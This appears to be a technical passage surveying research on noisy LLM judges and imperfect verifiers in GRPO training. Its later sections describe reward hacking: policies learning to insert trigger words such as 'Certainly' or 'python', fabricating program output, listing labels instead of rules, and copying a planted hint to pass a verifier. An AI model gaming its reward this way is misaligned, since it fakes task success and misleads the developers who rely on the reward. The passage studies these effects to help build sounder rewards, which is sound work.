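A judge whose scores are used as a training target may also favor text for reasons unrelated to coherence. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even among pairs where people preferred the human-written summary. People agreed very little about those pairs, so their preferences are a weak standard. But Liu and colleagues warned that a policy trained on such scores could overfit to the judge's own criteria.

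Han and colleagues' alternative to a prompted judge was a scorer trained on groups of correct and flawed solutions to the same problem. In a test on 299 mathematics problems that it hadn't seen, it scored the correct solution above a flawed one in 99% of pairs. The flawed solutions came from the same recipe as those in its training data, so this was an easier test than ranking a policy's own responses. Then they used each kind of score in training and measured how often the resulting code passed its tests:

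| Reward | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, plus prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.5% |
| Tests, plus trained scorer's score | 51.6% |
| Tests, plus trained scorer's score × uplift | 54.9% |

The first three results differ by only about nine of roughly 1,200 problems, which could be chance. The trained scorer helped only when its score was multiplied by the plan's measured effect on the frozen model. When the score was added on its own, it could reward a plan that was orderly and plausible but left out a condition the code needed.

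## Why a judge gives the same answer different scores

A judge may apply the right definition of coherence and still give answer D ("This is dangerous, as both slow your breathing.") a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. If every other answer in the group scores 7, GRPO's normalization gives D the same advantage for that one extra point as it would for a larger lead. Random sampling is one cause of the variation. Scores also change with the prompt wording, the rating scale, the order of the answers, the other text in the same call, and the model version.

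### Repeating an identical call

Most judges generate text as a policy does, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Suppose that for answer D the judge gives a 60% probability to the score 7, 25% to 8 and 15% to 6. Over many calls, the scores average 7.1 with a standard deviation of 0.62, and two calls give different scores more than half the time. If the judge writes a critique first, randomness in the critique also affects the score. For example, a critique that happens to open with a complaint makes a low score more likely.

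Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero. The judge then always picks the most probable token. Two identical calls can still give different scores because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 and then adding 100 gives 101. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the probabilities. This change is usually harmless, but it can switch the judge's output between 7 and 8 if the two are almost equally probable.

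Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured variation at temperature zero. They took 60 travel plans, each written for a group of two to eight people, and had three judges score them from 1 to 10. Each judge scored every plan five times unchanged, and then scored 55 versions that kept the same facts but changed the wording, order or formatting. The table gives the typical standard deviation of a plan's scores, which varied with the size of the travel group and the quality of the plan:

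| Judge | Same text repeated | Same content reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 | 0.35 to 1.31 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.39 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.51 to 1.33 | 0.62 to 1.31 |

Two of the three judges gave different scores to identical text. The experiment doesn't show that rounding was the cause, because a commercial service can vary in other ways.

### Changing the presentation

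Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same text the same score, but it raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 when Zheng and colleagues changed only the order in which the plan discussed its three travellers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five such orders, although some of that spread was ordinary variation between calls.

Zheng and colleagues assume that a careful person would score all the versions equally. That seems reasonable for the quality of a travel plan, but it would be a poor assumption for coherence, which depends partly on the order of the text.

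They trace some of the variation to the way a judge combines several considerations into one number. In one example, the judge rated five travellers' satisfaction with a plan at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. For one version of the text, it gave more weight than usual to the two unhappy travellers, and the overall score fell by 0.69. Such shifts in weighting explained only 2% to 7% of the variance on average, but a judge that combines clarity, order and relevance into one coherence score could vary in the same way.

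The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. A judge told to accept only what a response states directly will reject some answers that it would accept if told to credit anything reasonably implied. GRPO cancels a difference in strictness if it affects every response in a group equally, but not if it changes the verdict on only some of them.

### Scales and pairwise choices

A coarse scale forces the judge to round. An answer that falls between a 3 and a 4 on a 5-point scale can move a whole point for a trivial reason, while two answers of different quality can both get a 4. Wang and colleagues blame this loss of detail for the conflicts they found between judges' scores and their side-by-side choices. Their test covered about 10,800 pairs of answers to 580 questions. Besides the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, they tested GPT-4o and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller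 Llama's scores contradicted its choices in 36.7% of pairs.

They tried probability-weighted scores and a 100-point scale, separately and together:

| Conflicts between scores and choices | Llama, 70 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point scale, single score | 23.3% | 28.0% |
| Probability-weighted score | 17.1% | 25.5% |
| 100-point scale | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Both changes | 14.9% | 22.6% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, since tied scores can count as a conflict and finer scores rarely tie. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. On the 5-point scale, Wang and colleagues' method came closer than ordinary scoring to human-reviewed reference scores in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

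Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee stable scores either. When Gemini-3-Flash scored the better plans for eight travellers, rewording produced a variance of 1.57 when it gave a single overall score and 2.22 when it answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Each time an answer flips from yes to no, the total drops by that question's full weight.

### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one it reads first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges for this on 650 questions with six answers each. The judges compared every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two verdicts differed.

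In the easy version of the test, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which makes them more like the responses in a GRPO group. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
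| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The judges ran at their default temperatures, with one call per order, so the percentages reflect both the effect of order and random variation.

The judges also contradicted themselves across sets of answers, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For each question, Feng and colleagues counted the fewest verdicts they would have to change to rank the six answers consistently. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 1.1 of 30 verdicts in the easy version and 4.1 in the hard one. Judges' scores also disagreed with their pairwise choices more often when the answers were similar. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices for 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5%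 of hard ones.

Feng and colleagues suspect that a judge changes its criteria depending on which pair it is comparing. To test this, they had a judge write one list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. The remaining inconsistency must have other causes, or come from applying the fixed criteria unevenly.

### Disagreement between judges

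A provider may replace the model behind a name during training. If the new version gives higher scores to different responses, the policy starts to learn from a different reward. Choosing a dated version, where the provider offers one, avoids silent replacement while that version remains available.

A new version of a model is in effect a different judge, and different judges can disagree even if each always repeats its own verdicts. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six models check 624 citations in a long text that contained deliberate errors. For each citation, the models decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, or 30%, although in 44% of those cases only one model disagreed with the rest.

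Most disputes about relevance involved sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim, because the criterion didn't clearly separate relevance from factual support. Calling one judge a hundred times would not reveal this ambiguity if the judge always applied the criterion the same way. Rewriting the criterion might resolve it.

The same distinction affects comparisons with people. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of their questions, and found inconsistency in 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. They conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. But a different person judged each ordering of a pair, so that nobody could remember an earlier choice, and the human figures therefore include disagreement between people. The model figures compare each judge with itself, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's lower rate of 25.0% on hard pairs doesn't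 show that it is more consistent than a person.

### When noise reverses an advantage

How much a judge's noise matters depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose the true quality of the responses in a group has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is within the range for two of the judges that scored unchanged travel plans. The total variance is then 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, so only 0.25/0.89, or 28%, of the variance in the scores reflects quality.

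Averaging n independent calls divides the variance of the error by n. With four calls, the error variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality rises to 0.25/0.41, or 61%.

Zheng and colleagues work out how often such noise gives a response an advantage with the wrong sign. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which contains a small part of each response's own error. In a group of G responses, this reduces the variance of the error from σ² to σ²(1 − 1/G). If a response's true quality is d points above the group's average, its advantage is positive with probability

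Φ(d / (σ√(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below z. For a group of eight in the example above:

| Calls averaged | Share of variance that reflects quality | Correct sign, response 0.5 points from average | Correct sign, response 0.25 points from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 75% | 63% |
| 4 | 61% | 91% | 75% |
| 16 | 86% | 99.6% | 91% |

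With a single call, training pushes down a response that is half a point better than average about one time in four.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Zheng and colleagues consider its results optimistic, partly because most responses are within one standard deviation of the average. They also say that correlated errors within a group do more harm than independent ones, but that depends on how the errors are correlated, since an error that raises every score in the group equally does no harm.

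Averaging also can't remove an error that every call repeats. If a judge always gives answer C an extra point for its confident tone, the average of a hundred calls still contains that point. Suppose such repeated errors make up 0.32 of the judge's error variance in the example, which is half of the total. Four calls then raise the share of score variance that reflects quality to only 38%, and no number of calls can raise it above 44%. A policy can also learn to exploit these repeated errors.

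### Comparing ways to ask for a judgement

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how a judge's instructions affect its judgements and the policy that learns from them. They used GRPO, with groups of eight, to train two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric for the reward, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

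By default, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. The researchers changed one part of this procedure at a time. They tested each policy on two question sets in its subject, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. This gave 16 comparisons per change.

The first change replaced the judge's true-or-false verdict with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge. They also reduced ties between responses for every combination of policy, judge and subject. But a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The result with GPT-OSS-20B is more persuasive, though the comparisons are not independent because each trained policy was evaluated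 on two tests.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. Ratings improved the small judge's accuracy in three of four settings but reduced GPT-OSS-20B's in all four.

They also repeated each judgement five times. Ratings agreed more between calls than true/false answers did in seven of eight settings, but agreement is calculated differently for the two formats. Ratings of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 differ by an average of one point per pair, which counts as 90% agreement. If four calls return true and one returns false, only six of the ten pairs agree, which counts as 60%. The higher agreement for ratings may therefore reflect partial credit for near misses as well as greater stability.

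In the second change, the judge either gave its verdict before the critique or wrote no critique at all. Putting the verdict first gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, counting two ties for first place. It was best or tied for best in all eight settings with the small judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge into a wrong verdict.

Their results fit that explanation but suggest that the critique itself contributed little. With the small judge and the smaller policy, the score on one set of science questions was 0.302 when the critique came before the verdict, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 when the critique came after the verdict. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so any advantage over leaving the critique out must come from the different instructions or from chance.

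The judge's verdicts were most consistent across repeated calls when it wrote no critique. When it gave a verdict before writing a critique, the verdict was least sensitive to stricter or more lenient instructions in seven of eight settings, and most accurate in five. The judge also passed more responses this way than when it wrote the critique first, including more that should have failed.

The third change was to check all the criteria in one call. This takes less compute, but it gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons, and it reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small judge marked more criteria as true throughout the list, especially in the early and middle positions. On science questions, the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected.

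A smaller check used a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size. Ratings did better than true-or-false verdicts on three of four tests. Putting the verdict before the critique, rather than after it, also scored higher on three tests, but by at most 0.009, and scored 0.035 lower on the fourth. The check reported only each run's best score, so it is weak evidence about which procedure is more reliable for larger policies.

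### Why better judgements did not always give better policies

GPT-OSS-20B was a less accurate judge in every setting when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, yet the ratings usually produced the better policy. One reason is that accuracy is measured on each judgement separately, while GRPO uses the differences between scores within a group. Suppose eight answers all partly explain how alcohol and sleeping tablets interact. A strict true-or-false judge correctly marks all eight as failing the criterion, so they get the same score and the policy learns nothing from that criterion. Ratings from 3 to 6 might each be a point off and still show which explanations are better.

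This can't be the whole explanation, because fewer ties didn't reliably produce better policies either. With the small judge, putting the verdict first left more groups with identical rewards than putting the critique first, but the policies were better. In another case, GPT-OSS-20B gave identical rewards to 38.8% of groups when it wrote no critique and to 6.2% when it wrote one before the verdict. The policies trained on these rewards scored almost the same, at 0.323 and 0.321 on one medical test and 0.262 and 0.261 on the other. (The shares come from the first 80 steps of one run.)

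A judge that makes few errors can do more damage than one that scores every response too high by the same amount, if those few errors favour the worse responses in a group.

Many of the differences were small, so chance probably explains some of the mismatch. Both measurements also relied on GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the trained policies and was one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts, so neither measurement directly shows what people would prefer.

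In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether judges can rank one policy's responses. They had an untrained judge pick the best of several responses from a fixed policy. On a 100-point scale, the chosen response scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single response when the judge chose from four, and 17.2 points higher when it chose from 40. The judges could see the grading criteria, so these gains may overstate how well a judge would rank responses using only a short definition of coherence. But they show that the judges' rankings were more than noise.

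### Repeated calls and probability-weighted scores

Repeating calls is simple but takes a lot of compute. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1's would need more than 20 million judgements at four calls per response, or more than 200 million if the judge checked ten criteria separately.

Averaging can also create false differences between equally good responses. Suppose eight responses all deserve a 7 and each call has a 5% chance of returning an 8 instead. With one call per response, all eight scores are equal in 66% of groups, and GRPO correctly learns nothing from them. With the average of four calls, only 19% of groups are tied, because a single stray 8 raises a response's average to 7.25. That difference is enough to produce a full-sized advantage. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number restores most of the ties, and using Dr. GRPO reduces the effect of the stray differences.

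Some judges, such as Gemini-3-Flash, repeat their scores exactly, so more identical calls add nothing. A developer could instead vary the wording of the judge's instructions between calls. The judge should score every response in the group with the same set of wordings, or differences in strictness between wordings will add noise to the comparison.

A probability-weighted score can give much of the benefit of averaging in a single call. In the earlier example of answer D, the weighted score is 7.1 every time, whereas individual calls return 6, 7 or 8. Weighting also limits the damage from rounding. If 7 and 8 are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the probabilities moves the weighted score only slightly, not by a whole point.

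The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also works best when the judge scores before writing any critique. If the judge samples a critique first, the probabilities depend on that critique, so the score still varies between calls. Weighted scores rarely tie, so they have the same drawback as averages when the responses are equally good.

There is some evidence that finer scores help training. Wang and colleagues used a judge's scores to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained two policies on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which doesn't use a separate reward function. Switching from a 5-point score to a probability-weighted 100-point score raised one policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o, from 20.9% to 24.2% and the other's from 15.1% to 18.8%. After a correction for length, the gains were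 less than two percentage points. The results also may not carry over to GRPO, which, unlike DPO, divides by a group's standard deviation.

### Comparing responses within a group

Pairwise comparison seems to suit GRPO, which uses only the relative quality of the responses in a group. The reward can be the share of comparisons that a response wins. Judging each pair in both orders cancels any constant preference for the first answer, but the number of judge calls grows quickly with group size. A group of eight has 28 pairs and needs 56 calls, compared with eight calls to rate each response once, and a group of 16 needs 240.

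Each response in a group of eight takes part in 14 of those comparisons, so its win rate averages out some noise. But with the same 56 calls, the developer could average seven ratings of each response. Comparison is the better use only if the judge is considerably better at choosing between answers than at rating them, and Feng and colleagues' results on similar answers make that doubtful for many judges. A win rate also doesn't show how much better one response is than another, or whether any response in the group is good.

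Using the judge's probabilities can reduce contradictions here too. The usual approach records a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. Wang and colleagues instead added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders and chose the most probable outcome. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the share of four-answer sets that contained a contradiction fell from 7.2% to 1.9%, but the judge's agreement with the reference choices rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

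### Using several judges

Using several judges can cancel errors that one judge makes on every call, if the others don't make the same errors. Each judge needs to score every response in the group. Otherwise, a response may get a higher reward just because its judge is more lenient.

Feng and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of three judges was only slightly more consistent than using the best single judge in the panel. On similar answers, inconsistency fell from 25.0% to 24.5% for a strong panel and from 41.5% to 40.0% for a weaker one. That is a small improvement for three times as many calls, and smaller than the benefit of writing the criteria once per question, although the two experiments may not have used the same judges.

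Letting copies of a model debate usually made its judgments less consistent. Inconsistency on similar answers rose from 38.6% to 65.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell from 64.9% to 51.8% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but that model became less consistent on the easy answers.

Another option is to train the judge to be consistent. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages, the last of which rewarded it when its individual scores matched its pairwise choices. Training raised the model's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the last stage, agreement was 74.5%. Training a judge takes extra work up front, but each judgement afterwards needs only one call.

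A cheaper judge can also make repeated calls affordable. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 at judging relevance, and the two were statistically indistinguishable at judging factual support. At June 2026 prices, one call to Claude Opus 4.6 cost about as much as 23 calls to GPT-5-mini. Both models had helped produce the reference labels, which a person then reviewed, so their measured accuracy may be too high. Even so, for the price of one Claude Opus 4.6 call, a developer could call GPT-5-mini several times and check whether its errors change from call to call.

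## How much reward error training can tolerate

Whether training tolerates reward errors depends on the kind of error. Some policies have learned well from verifiers that gave the wrong reward a fifth of the time, while others have collapsed when trained with verifiers that were rarely wrong when training began.

### When errors only slow learning down

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, and neither probability depends on the response's wording. If an attempt is correct with probability c, its expected reward is

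c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c

Suppose a reward function gives 1 or 0, wrongly rewarding a fraction a of incorrect responses and failing to reward a fraction b of correct ones. A policy that answers correctly with probability c then receives an average reward of a + (1 − a − b)c, which rises with c as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, a correct response receives 0.80 on average and an incorrect one receives 0.05. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.275 and one that succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.50, so the better policy still scores higher.

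GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant a. The multiplier, 1 − a − b, remains. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or J, and here it is 0.75. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what it does to the advantages. On average, a correct response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards that the verifier gives. The errors change s as well, so the loss depends on how hard the question is. For large groups, the figures are:

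| Correct responses | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, a = 0.05 and b = 0.20 | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.65 | 58% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.52 | 76% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.76 | 38% |

The gap shrinks most on easy questions, where about four in five of the rejected responses are correct.

Rad and colleagues then follow the probability of a wrong solution over a whole training run. If J is positive, the probability falls toward zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, the probability rises toward one. They conclude that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not the final outcome. They estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as an error-free one.

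Their formulas for the end of training are less encouraging. The policy's remaining error falls as the inverse square of the number of steps if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as the inverse of the number of steps if it sometimes does. With such a verifier, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps, rather than 10 times as many.

When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks with random errors, learning reversed at J = 0, as their theory predicts. But results can differ at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also point out that a penalty for drift can hold the policy at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

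### What random noise costs in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the best-known case for tolerance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard collection with three tests per problem. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They flipped the results at random during training and graded the policies on 90 other problems using the true results.

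Without noise, the average score near the end of training was 0.890. When Plesner and colleagues flipped every result for 5% to 20% of the groups, the score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score. At 30% it was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. They warn that these estimates don't establish a safe threshold. At 20% noise, their confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

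Flipping a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so with 20% of groups flipped, the average advantage is still 60% of the correct one. If all eight responses in a group deserve the same reward, they still get equal rewards after the flip. A judge or keyword check, however, makes mistakes on single responses. If eight responses are all correct and the verifier flips each reward independently with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups contain a false difference in reward that GRPO trains on.

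Plesner and colleagues compared several forms of noise, all at 10%:

| Results flipped together | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The last three rows each come from only one or two runs, but in both models noise on single responses did more damage than noise on whole groups.

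In two further runs, a judge predicted the test results and the tests themselves were not run. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward went up. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it accepted something. The smaller judge's run looks like reward hacking, but a single run per judge isn't enough to establish the cause.

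Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### Why random rewards helped some models

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that a policy can improve even when the reward ignores the response, although such a reward has J = 0 and the policy should learn nothing from it. As Gupta and Joshi recount, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

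The original explanation is GRPO's clipping. At ε = 0.2, clipping never limits increases for a token that already has a probability of 0.9, but it removes the incentive to lower that probability below 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, but because clipping limits only the decreases, training reinforces what the policy already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math included code-style reasoning.

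Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family benefit too, but the question remains open.

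A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was accurate. A second run with random rewards, like the one in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, shows how much the score rises without an accurate reward.

### One kind of wrong answer that usually passes

The formula for expected reward assumes that the error rates don't depend on wording. Suppose that for ordinary attempts, which are correct 30% of the time, wrong answers pass at a rate of a = 0.05 and correct answers fail at a rate of b = 0.20, but one style of wrong answer passes 90% of the time. On average, an ordinary attempt earns 0.275 and an answer in that style earns 0.90. Even a policy that was always right would average only 0.80, so learning to solve the task doesn't remove the incentive to use that style.

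A developer could easily miss this because, if 1% of responses use the style at first, the overall false-positive rate is 6.2% instead of 5%, and J is 0.74. Yet in a large group, a response in that style gets an average advantage of +1.38, compared with +1.15 for a correct response. As the style spreads, the false-positive rate approaches 90% and J falls to about −0.10, so more training makes the policy worse.

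A developer who knows a and b can correct for random errors by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b). A correct response is then worth 1 on average and a wrong one 0. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* applies its corrections after normalization. In the example, however, an answer in the favoured style would still be worth 1.13. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against errors a policy can exploit.

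If the exploit's style passed only half the time, ordinary attempts would receive more reward on average once more than 60% of them were correct.

### Rewarding "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and exploitable errors side by side. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using DAPO for 500 steps, and gave an otherwise perfect verifier one defect at a time. The table shows how often the trained models' answers were correct:

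| Verifier's defect | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
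| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen scored about three points lower when the reward accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 85 points lower when it accepted one word. Egashira and colleagues say random noise delays training but has little effect on final performance. That fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points short after training with random rejections.

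The last two verifiers had the same defect. A policy could earn full reward by adding a single word, "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other, to an otherwise normal solution. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then worked through the sum. With "python", it instead wrote something that looked like a program and invented the program's output, and training reinforced that habit along with the word.

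Egashira and colleagues measured this association with what they call the conditional advantage. They took the responses that contained a phrase, calculated their advantages under a perfect verifier and averaged them. They then made about 60 phrases into triggers, one per training run. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
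|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding phrases that accompanied good answers led to a plateau, because learning stopped once every response contained the phrase. Rewarding a common phrase that accompanied bad answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt repeatedly. A rarer phrase that accompanied bad answers faded, because correct solutions displaced it before it could spread.

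Even rewarding the word "python" did no harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word. The defect also did little harm to the two original models when "python" earned the reward only half the time. Although that was still higher than their initial success rate of about 20%, they probably learned arithmetic before they began writing "python" often.

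A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared accepting near misses on only one side of the right number with accepting them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

The check for "dangerous" has the same kind of defect when the policy already uses the word. If most answers containing it are sound warnings, training will probably level off with a policy that always writes "dangerous" and is sometimes wrong. If many of those answers say "not dangerous", the final policy could be much worse.

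### Errors that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues chose their defects, so their results don't show how often real verifiers have exploitable defects. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) provides a natural case. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Trained models often listed the labels one by one instead of stating a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. In a training run, the verifier's reward and the true reward diverged after about 250 steps, and the gap reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. A stricter verifier, which also tested the answer on structurally equivalent versions of the task, kept the gap near zero.

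Natural errors can also be nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, using one of two rewards in each run. One reward came from the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other came from a later set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward, kept everything else the same, and had fixed the main analysis in advance.

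On new tasks, the policies trained with the larger test set scored 0.20 points higher. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang set as the limit for a negligible difference. If anything, the comparison favoured the larger set, because Zhang graded the results with tests of the same kind.

The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang judged 48% of the 2,821 suspect programs they accepted to be wrong. But the policy didn't learn to produce more of them. The share of accepted errors was about as high in the first steps as later, and it didn't grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had no single trick to learn. A wrong program that passes three weak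 tests on one task is unlikely to help on the next, whereas listing labels works on every logic puzzle.

Two other small models gave similar results on the main measurements. But all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn a trick that these didn't.

Errors that a policy can't exploit still hurt training when there are enough of them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

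An error's rate helps predict how much it will harm training only when the policy can't trigger the error. If it can, a low initial rate does little to limit the harm, and the outcome depends more on how often the policy already writes the triggering text, how reliably that text earns the reward, and whether it works across many prompts.

### How accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically why the starting point matters. In their simplest example, the policy has three possible responses: a correct one with probability g, a wrong one that passes with probability h, and one that fails. The first two earn the same reward. Under idealized training, the logarithm of h/g changes at a rate proportional to

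(1 − g − h)(h − g)

Training widens the gap in frequency between the accepted error and the correct answer, in favor of whichever is already more common. Similarly, in the theory of Rad and colleagues, the most common of several equally rewarded solutions eventually dominates.

A second effect arises in language models because all responses share the same weights. An update that favours correct answers over failures can also make accepted errors more likely. For example, learning to write fluent sentences containing "dangerous" raises the probability of both D, a correct warning, and C, which says "not dangerous".

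Moya and colleagues simulated training with different initial shares of errors among the accepted responses. Correctness improved when the share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

They also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it, so the result shows how far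 a model can exploit a flawed verifier but doesn't show how often this happens.

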